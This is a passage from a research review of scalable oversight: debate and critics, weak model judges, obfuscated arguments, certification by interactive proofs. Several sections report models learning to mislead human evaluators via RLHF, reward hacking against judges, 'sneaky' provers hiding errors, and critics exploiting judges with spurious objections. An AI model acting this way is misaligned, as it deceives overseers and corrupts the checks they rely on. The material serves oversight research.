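| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not significant. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure.

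The difference between the pairings has a lot to do with how good the critic was. The next table shows shares of the wrong answers, worked out from the published error counts. They are approximate because some consultancies covered slightly different questions or answers.

| Explainer and critic | Endorsed by the critic | Accepted by the judge in consultancy | Accepted by the judge in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
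| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 38% | 43% |

For the three pairings that gained, the critic endorsed far fewer wrong answers than the judge accepted on its own. In debate, the judge's false acceptance rate moved close to the critic's, so the judge therefore missed many of the errors that the critic missed. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most from debate but still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

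The critic helped judges tell correct answers from wrong ones, whereas telling a judge to be conservative mostly moves its cut-off for accepting answers. Qwen3.5-35B rejected about 5% of correct answers both with and without the critic, but its d′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 1.4 to 2.1 with the critic. The critic also helped Claude Opus 4.5 accept more correct answers. This judge rejected many correct solutions when it saw only the answer. Adding the critic's opening statement made it accept 33 percentage points more of the correct answers and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. For this judge, debate led to fewer false acceptances than consultancy, but not fewer than reading the answer alone.

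### Checking the critic or taking its word

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic has to classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. It isn't enough for the critic's model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairings, including the two in which debate had no effect.

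A critic helped the judge on one programming problem. The program had to build a tree with n nodes and a given sum of subtree sizes. It rejected only sums below n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic named the correct minimum, the judge found the error by testing an impossible sum for a tree with three nodes, an input that neither debater had tested.

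The judge gpt-oss-20B dismissed a critic's correct objection. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1, and the critic pointed to that input. The judge replied with a table that wrongly showed the program treating 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. The ranges cover versions with and without the later speeches.

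| Judge | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

A critic apparently led the last two judges to do less work, much as a false note about an expert's opinion led other judges to abandon their own findings. No human checked Claude's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss-20B is too large to be sampling error. In both pairings without a gain, the critic was also no better than the judge. The experiment therefore can't show whether a careless judge would benefit from a good critic, or a careful judge from a poor one.

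In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, it had accepted the explainer's framing of the problem and checked the solution only within that framing. The critic and the explainer were copies of the same model, which may have made this more likely. Critics also objected to between 4% and 16% of the correct solutions to the programming problems, sometimes because they had traced the code wrongly.

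### How much a critic can replace

In one case, a weak judge with a critic did better than a stronger judge without one. Without a critic, replacing the judge Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B raised macro-F1 from 0.692 to 0.805. With a critic, the smaller judge reached 0.833 and the larger one 0.837, a gain of only 3.3 points for the larger judge.

Part of the original 14-point gain came from the judge's prompt, which included instructions to distrust the explainer and construct a test of its own. With this prompt, the smaller judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. Removing the instructions helped the smaller judge in consultancy but made almost no difference in debate. With the simpler prompt and the larger judge, the gain from debate was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

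More text from the explainer's side did not make up for the lack of a critic. Showing the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, did not significantly help Qwen3.5-35B and made Qwen3-4B worse.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time, so the whole benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Omitting the later replies saves computation, but their lack of effect also means that the experiments hardly test the theory of Irving and colleagues, in which successive replies narrow a large disagreement to one checkable point. The evidence mostly supports asking for a single independent critique.

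Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish their two conditions as a general rule. They also can't fully separate the conditions from overall capability, since the three pairings that gained were also the most capable. The two null results don't rule out gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

The results also depend on labels that match what the task asks for. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of wrong solutions with debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced the increase to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and an automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the benchmark's tasks. For a related reason, they left out mathematics problems graded by their final answer. In one trial, the final number was right, but the critic endorsed the solution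 without checking the step it depended on, so the correct verdict on the answer was not evidence that the explanation was sound.

### Wider gaps between judge and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the judge's success changes as the capability gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which originated in chess. If J is a model's rating as a judge and D is a model's rating as a debater, the judge picks the right side with probability

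1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

They measured the capability gap with a separate, general rating from Chatbot Arena. A 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's response about ten times out of eleven.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, a model's rating as a judge rose with its general rating, while its rating as a debater stayed flat. A better debater argues better for both sides, which may be why its skill did not make the judge's task harder. The judge's ability mattered much more, so the estimated chance of success fell as the judge became weaker relative to the debaters. At a gap of 400 rating points, it was only 51.7%. That estimate assumes that intermediate models, each judging a slightly stronger one, are used wherever they improve the odds.

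The exact figure is uncertain. The researchers used only 20 questions from each dataset, and their models' general ratings spanned 274 points, so the estimate for 400 points extrapolates beyond the data. On BoolQ, one of the four datasets, judges hardly improved with general ability. The ratings also mix what a judge learned from the debate with what it already knew. Still, the result is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' finding that Gemma 7B, their weakest judge, did not benefit from debate.

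### Flaws that nobody can locate

A better judge would not help if the opponent couldn't find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how they kept changing the rules of debates between people, mostly about physics questions, to stop dishonest debaters from winning. One new rule let debaters cross-examine each other about what an earlier statement meant. But Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments with a few wrong steps, where both debaters may know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which steps are wrong.

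Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number with more than 600 digits. Mathematicians can prove it is not prime without knowing its factors. A dishonest debater claims it is prime, picks some number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which without finding a factor. With a number small enough to factor, such as 221, the opponent could refute the claim by naming 13.

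Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of its kind. In the physics debates, however, dishonest arguments were hard to tell from honest ones. A debater can construct such a dishonest argument without knowing the truth. The debater picks many claims, each probably true if its answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if its answer is wrong, and argues that each claim supports the answer. Some of the claims are probably false, but the opponent doesn't know which.

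Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge that checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The rest of the time, it sees what it would see if the argument were correct. An honest opponent can insist that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent would say the same about a correct argument. The judge could tell the two cases apart if it knew that the opponent would have found any error that existed, but the honest debater may have no way to prove that.

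Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. Irving and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming agents with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2023) and later researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have worked on protocols that require less of the honest debater.

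The programming problems and grid puzzles hardly test this difficulty, because a single failing input or wrong cell exposes a wrong answer. On these tasks, a critic's agreement is useful evidence. Qwen3.5-122B endorsed about 95% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones, so its endorsement multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 3.5. Claude Opus 4.6 endorsed 97% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, so its endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.9. With an obfuscated argument, even a very capable critic is about as likely to find nothing wrong when the answer is false as when it is true. The multiplier is then close to 1, so the critic's agreement gives the judge almost no reason to accept the answer.

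## When the explainer is trained on the judge's score

Most of the debaters and critics described so far were ready-made models that researchers prompted to argue but had not trained to win over the judge. But developers often use judges' scores as training rewards, and the explanations then change in response to the scores. A judge that measured accuracy well before this training may measure it badly afterwards, even if the judge hasn't changed.

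### What selection does to a score

Choosing the highest-scoring of several explanations is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a model explains whether certain numbers are prime, and a judge scores each explanation from 0 to 10 and accepts any that score above 5. 60% of the explanations are correct and get an 8. Another 30% contain a division error, which the judge detects, and get a 3. The remaining 10% stop testing divisors too early, like the explanation that 221 is prime. The judge misses this omission and gives them a 9 because they are shorter and tidier.

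| Explanations to choose from | Average score of the chosen one | Chance that it is correct | Wrong choices that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 60% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.7 | 72% | 68% |
| 4 | 8.3 | 65% | 98% |
| 16 | 8.8 | 19% | 100% |

If any of the n explanations stops too early, the chosen one does too, so the chance of that error is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The chance of a correct choice is 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ. Choosing between two explanations raises accuracy because it removes most of the division errors. With more than two, the score keeps rising while accuracy falls.

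If the early stops had scored 8, like the correct explanations, selection would have raised accuracy to about 86%, but nearly all the remaining mistakes would have been ones the judge can't detect. In either case, the judge's error rates from before selection don't apply to the selected explanations. Before selection, this judge accepts every correct explanation and rejects 75% of the wrong ones. An evaluator who used those rates to correct the pass rate for the best of four would estimate an accuracy of 99%, when the true figure is 65%.

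Reinforcement learning has an effect similar to selection because it makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. It can also go further, leading to explanations that the original model would almost never have written. Raising the reward without getting better at the intended task is called *reward hacking*.

### Training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a model on an automatic imitation of human ratings. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and its reward came from models trained on human judgments. The other wrote programs, and its reward came from two simple tests chosen to resemble the checks people had made in a pilot study.

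Other people, who were experienced readers and programmers, then judged whether the answers or programs were correct. Their handicap was a time limit of three minutes for an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for a program. The study scored answers with arguments in the first task and programs in the second, not explanations alone.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
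|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems are counted can't explain the increase.

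The first two columns also indicate which outputs received the extra approval. If correctness stayed exactly the same, approval rose by the number of extra wrong outputs accepted minus the number of extra correct ones rejected, and errors rose by the sum of the two. For programs, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first row, people accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 judged and rejected about 5 more correct ones, so they had become worse at telling right from wrong as well as more willing to accept answers.

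The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

Those models are small and old, but Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a larger effect with a model judge. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge and explainer began as the same model, so there was no capability gap. The set-up also suppressed the model's reasoning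 before it answered, so the experiment mainly tested the scoring of answers.

The explainer also fooled judges that had played no part in its training. Even when three judges from different model families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training, because the training had produced mistakes that many judges miss.

How far such a score can be inflated depends on how often the explainer is wrong. If p is the share of correct answers, the formula for the pass rate from the discussion of calibration gives

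pass rate − p = (1 − p)(1 − TNR) − p(1 − TPR) ≤ 1 − p.

An explainer that is right 20% of the time can therefore look up to 80 points better than it is, while one that is right 90% of the time can look at most 10 points better. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 8.6 points. This limit applies only to the average, so the judge could still accept every wrong answer a strong explainer gives.

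Zhou also found that the judge's false acceptance rate fell from 71.9% to 1.2% when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the explainer's. The rate stayed at zero when this stricter verdict was used as the reward. But the judge was in practice much stronger than the explainer. Only the explainer had its reasoning suppressed, so the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the explainer had got wrong. The method would protect a weak judge much less, because the judge's false acceptance rate could be as high as its error rate on the questions that the explainer gets wrong.

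### Training for explanations that are easy to check

True labels prevent this kind of hacking, but rewarding only correct answers can make the explanations unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose strongly, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

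The researchers then tried a training method with a *prover*, which writes solutions, and a much smaller *verifier*, which scores them. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns from solutions with true labels to score correct ones above wrong ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for solutions that are wrong and convince it.

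The next round starts with a fresh verifier trained partly on the new solutions, so it can learn from mistakes that fooled the previous one.

The results depended on the capability gap between the prover and the verifier, measured by the computation spent on pretraining each. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check solutions at all and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but poorly chosen training settings might also explain both failures.

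To test whether people benefited, the study had 75 raters make 15,983 judgments, with a limit of 45 seconds each. The raters judged whether the whole solution was correct, but the labels came from comparing final answers. After the last round, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the model before training, and the helpful prover solved substantially more problems than that model. But it solved fewer than the model trained only on correctness, a loss of accuracy called the *legibility tax*.

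The training also made the sneaky prover's mistakes subtler from round to round. People found them harder to spot, though this finding comes from a pilot with only ten raters and a flawed design. Still, the same model learned both to write solutions that were easy to check and to hide errors, depending on the role in its prompt. Readable solutions from the helpful role therefore don't guarantee protection against an explainer that is trying to mislead.

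Another experiment removed the true labels from the prover's reward and left only the verifier's score. Provers could then exploit small verifiers until fewer than 20% of their solutions were correct. Retraining the verifiers on labelled examples of these failures made them harder to fool, but in the same pilot people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. Training provers against a small verifier did not seem to be enough without also rewarding correct solutions.

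Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding the legibility tax by training two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the "translator", learns to turn its solutions into a form that a less capable system can check. The solver's own reasoning can then stay unreadable. The translations may be unfaithful, however, because rewarding the translator for checkable solutions doesn't reward it for reporting how the solver actually reached its answer.

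### Rewarding reasoning that predicts behaviour

Faithfulness needs a different reward. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, by Hase and Potts, rewards a model's written reasoning when a predictor can use it to forecast the model's answer to a related question.

In one version, the researchers added a hint to the question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The predictor had to work out from the reasoning what the model would answer without the hint. The score was the square root of TPR × TNR, where TPR is the share of hint-driven answers that the predictor flagged and TNR is the share of other answers that it did not flag. Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the predictor flagged 12% of the hint-driven answers before training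 and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. The trained model could still defer to a hint, but it now acknowledged this in its reasoning.

The gains were far smaller on ordinary related questions, such as the same question about a different material. On two datasets, the benefit of reading the reasoning over seeing only the model's first answer grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0. On two others, predictions improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because the reasoning had become more informative. A model can therefore raise even this score without explaining itself better. On MMLU there was no improvement.

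A planted hint is an easier case because the reasoning needs to mention only one known influence. Training was also much less effective for hints against an answer. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 53% to 57% on these hints, and from 34% to 72% on hints in favour of an answer. The predictors in these experiments were not clearly weaker than the models they predicted, so the results don't show how the method would work with a weak reader.

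### Training with an opponent

Debate might help when there are no labels at all. Irving and colleagues proposed it as a way to train models, though most later experiments used it only to help a judge decide. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), including some of the team behind the 2024 study of weak judges, tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, with a model's verdicts as the reward.

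A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, received no training and solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of unfavourable votes. All the scores concern final answers, not the quality of the reasoning.

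| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True labels | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of true labels. Its more important effect came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. The solver had learned to win votes in ways unrelated to the mathematics. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though its weights were frozen. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the correlation persisted for much longer. This is valuable because a developer without labels can't tell when to stop training.

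Some of that stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. There were also only three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with true labels.

When trained on true labels, the solver earned much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones, but when trained on the judge's scores, the difference was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. Persuading the judge would then be easier to learn than solving the problems, which could explain why hacking is so common. Asking for short numbered steps, which should have made the solutions easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and made performance degrade faster.

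Rebuttals also mattered more than in debates without training, where they had made no measurable difference. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped further. The solver then became almost as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a critic. With the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help.

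The critics did not become more honest. The prompt told them to confirm correct solutions, and early in training they often did, but later they rarely conceded because every vote against the solver earned them reward. The judge therefore loses the evidence that an untrained critic's agreement can provide and has to check each objection itself. Without a word limit, critics quickly won almost every debate by exploiting the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

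They contrast their findings with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model judge. In that work, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their solver could answer at the start.

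The two results are compatible. A solver can improve as long as correct solutions receive a higher average reward than wrong ones. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 70% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones, the solver is still rewarded more for correct solutions, even though the verdict on any single solution is unreliable. Better answers from the explainer are therefore not evidence that the judge's score has stayed accurate.

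It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained. Kenton and colleagues cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who selected the best of many solutions instead of training a model. They found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, using a critic that was not trained alongside the solver was no better than using none. Training the solver may expose weaknesses in a fixed critic that selecting from a limited number of solutions does not.

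### Easier to check, or only more convincing

Both kinds of training can make readers accept more correct explanations, so the difference between them has to be in how often readers accept wrong ones. In this invented example, 60% of the explanations are correct both before and after training.

| | Correct accepted | Wrong rejected | d′ | c | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 60% | 1.10 | −0.29 | 64% |
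| After training, easier to check | 90% | 80% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 62% |
| After training, only more convincing | 92% | 35% | 1.02 | −0.90 | 81% |

Explanations that are easier to check raise d′, while those that are only more convincing lower c. The second kind has a higher pass rate, so a reward based on pass rate favours persuasion.

This kind of test needs readers whose verdicts were not part of the reward, as well as labelled wrong explanations from the trained model. Kirchner et al. and Wen et al. both used such readers, but got opposite results.

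The main difference between those two studies was the reward. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their helpful prover for convincing the verifier only when the prover's answer was right, and they retrained the verifier on the mistakes that had fooled earlier verifiers. Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for approval whether or not the models were right, and the source of that reward never improved. Debate training, which uses no labels, falls in between. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, it slowed the judge's decline but did not make the judge clearly better than it was at the start.

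Weak judges are most needed on the problems where labels are scarcest. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will also write checkable explanations for problems without them, but they tested only grade-school mathematics. Hase and Potts found limited transfer, which is a reason for caution. Their models became more open about unfamiliar hints of the same kind, but hardly more open about hints against an answer, and they saw no transfer between planted hints and ordinary related questions.

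## What a weak judge's score needs in order to certify an explanation

A developer with no ground-truth label for a new explanation may want to use the judge's verdict instead. The judge's acceptance then has to *certify* the explanation, meaning that it supports a stated property with a stated bound on the error. A score of 9 out of 10 specifies neither a property nor an error bound, so it needs to come with a claim such as "the argument is correct, and this judge accepts at most 1% of incorrect arguments."

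A procedure that certifies claims must be both sound and complete. It is *sound* if it rarely accepts a wrong claim, whatever the explainer does, and *complete* if it usually accepts a correct claim that comes with a good argument. Soundness alone isn't enough, because a judge that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calls a review (δ, γ)-certified if it accepts any false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Soundness is a stronger condition than a low false acceptance rate, because a soundness bound has to hold for every false claim and every explainer, while the rate is an average over some set of wrong items.

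The probability that an accepted claim is true depends on the share of all claims that are true, as well as on soundness. With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.10, about 95% of accepted claims are true if half of all claims are, but only 67% if one claim in ten is.

### A weak verifier and an all-powerful prover

A judge can certify the claims of a far stronger explainer. In an *interactive proof*, an idea from the 1980s, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that has unlimited power and may be lying.

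A standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but no relabelling turns one into the other. With thousands of points, such a difference can be very hard to find. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. Each round of the test has three steps:

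1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph's points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph that the verifier chose. If it is wrong, the verifier rejects the claim.

If the claim is true, the shuffled graph matches only one of the originals, and the prover can always work out which, so the verifier accepts. If the claim is false, a shuffled copy of one graph could equally be a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess the coin flip and is right half the time. The probability that the verifier accepts a false claim after k rounds is therefore at most 1/2^k, which is below one in a million after 20 rounds.

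The verifier only has to toss a coin, shuffle labels and compare two names. The bound holds only because the prover can't see the coin. The verifier ends up with overwhelming evidence that the graphs differ, but no explanation of where they differ.

### Proof checkers and understanding

Proof checkers are another kind of weak verifier. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard optimization problems. The proof checker Lean certified that every step of the proof follows from fixed rules.

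The certificate covers the theorem as stated in Lean's formal language, so a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the conjecture. That takes far less reading than checking the proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of papers from the same release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results, which have no certificate, "could have issues".

Lean's acceptance does not make the proof a good explanation. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the new proofs, if any. He quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, partly because it cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied. Lean checked the formal version, so its acceptance does not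 show whether the paper is well written.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now treats correctness and understanding separately. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* observes that AI tools let people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. Each submission for 2027 therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Experts can judge from a talk whether an author understands a proof, but nobody has an error bound for that judgment.

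### An argument for certification by a model judge

A model judge has neither a secret coin nor fixed rules of proof, so the case for using it has to be statistical. It needs four premises:

1. The judge accepted few of the wrong explanations in a labelled set.
2. New explanations resemble the labelled ones.
3. Nothing has shaped the explanations to please this judge.
4. The property that the labels record is the property that the certificate names.

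If all four hold, the judge's false acceptance rate on new explanations should be about as low as on the labelled ones, however weak the judge is.

The first premise requires more labels than evaluators may expect. Suppose a judge rejects all 300 wrong explanations in a test. If its false acceptance rate were p, it would do this with probability (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. So the judge's true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With three false acceptances, the limit rises to about 2.6%. The table compares a judge that makes no mistakes on wrong explanations with the graph test.

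| Highest false acceptance rate allowed | Wrong items the judge must reject | Answers to label if 95% are correct | Rounds of the graph test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 580 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | about 5,980 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 59,900 | 10 |

Counting how often the judge accepts wrong answers takes more work when the explainer is better, because wrong answers are rarer. The labelers may also miss the same errors as the judge and label those explanations correct, so the judge's mistakes on them aren't counted.

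The best response is to produce wrong items on purpose, for instance by planting known errors in correct explanations. This takes little effort and makes the labels certain, but planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* provides some evidence, though it scored answers rather than explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it and gave a verdict. When the researchers gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to defend a wrong one, Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the judge was a smaller model and that its defence should be convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), which is not a significant increase.

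Haiku did worse on Sonnet's honest mistakes, accepting 7 of 47 (15%) without Sonnet changing its answer. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because the honest mistakes fell on questions that Sonnet, and probably Haiku, found hard, while the deliberate errors covered all 198 questions. An evaluator who tested Haiku only on deliberate errors might have underestimated how often it would accept honest mistakes.

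### When the explanations change

The second premise can fail for the same two models when the questions get harder. On 513 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers (32%) and 24 of its 96 correct ones (25%). On the science questions, it had accepted 67% of the correct answers. Its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5 on the science questions and by 0.8 on the harder ones. Allowing for chance, the second figure could be 1 or slightly more, but either way Haiku's acceptance was no longer useful evidence.

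An evaluator can answer this objection by labelling a random sample of the explanations the judge will score, and by continuing to label samples while the judge is in use. Because the samples are random, the labelled explanations represent the new ones. But if nobody can check the hardest explanations, the evaluator has to assume that the judge performs as well on them as on easier ones.

Even a representative sample can only give the judge's average error rate. If 1% of an explainer's wrong explanations fall in the judge's blind spot, the judge could accept all of them and still have a false acceptance rate of 1%. A user can't tell from the verdict whether an accepted explanation is one of these. The graph test avoids this problem because its bound holds for every pair of isomorphic graphs.

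The third premise fails if developers train the explainer on the judge's score or use that score to pick the best of several explanations, because both favour errors that the judge misses. Certifying with a judge that played no part in training or selection helps, but training against one judge can also produce errors that fool others. Developers can also have a model try to fool the judge and report how often it succeeds, but this only measures resistance to the attacks tried. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* warns that its two deceptive strategies do not represent every possible strategy, and that an average success rate is not evidence for a bound that has to hold against any explainer. Relying on the premise therefore requires knowing how the explainer was trained, which an outside evaluator may have no way to find out.

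### When the labels record something else

Labels often record only whether the final answer is right. If a judge was tested against such labels, its acceptance of an explanation can certify at most that the answer is right.

The evaluator can either certify only what the labels cover or collect labels that cover more. Certifying only the answer is enough for a user who just wants to know whether 221 is prime. To certify the reasoning, the evaluator needs experts to label it as well as the answer, as the financial analysts did for Krumdick and colleagues. To certify that an explanation is clear, the evaluator has to test whether its intended readers understand it. To certify that it is faithful, the evaluator has to get labels from the explainer's behaviour, as in prediction tests, and give the judge more than the text of the explanation.

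### Checks with a known chance of catching an error

Some researchers try to replace the statistical premises with formal proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a review in which a person questions a model and counts only checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. In its main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. This claim might consist of 100 requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. The organizer picks one at random and checks it against the records.

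Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check. Here it is 0.99, because a faulty schedule may violate only one requirement. Let c be the lowest probability that the organizer executes a check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and passes n checks with probability at most q̄ⁿ. The organizer accepts once this bound has fallen to δ, and rejects as soon as a check fails. With c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991, and reaching δ = 0.05 takes 332 passed checks. That is more than three times the number of requirements on the list. A true claim also has to survive all 332 checks, and its guaranteed chance of doing so, 0.9^332, is practically zero.

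Other claims need far fewer checks. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a reviewer can choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less arithmetic than the full multiplication. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time. In one worked example, a person who does five such checks accepts at most 3.3% of wrong products and at least 91% of correct ones. If the person spends the same total effort on full multiplication, the upper bound on accepting a wrong product is 6.2%, because a long calculation gives them more chances to make a mistake. The comparison uses assumed figures for human reliability, since the researchers did not test people.

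The two cases differ in how many of the possible checks a false claim would fail. A wrong matrix product fails at least half of them, while a faulty schedule may fail one in a hundred. An explanation with a single omission, like the one that leaves out dividing 221 by 13, is more like the schedule.

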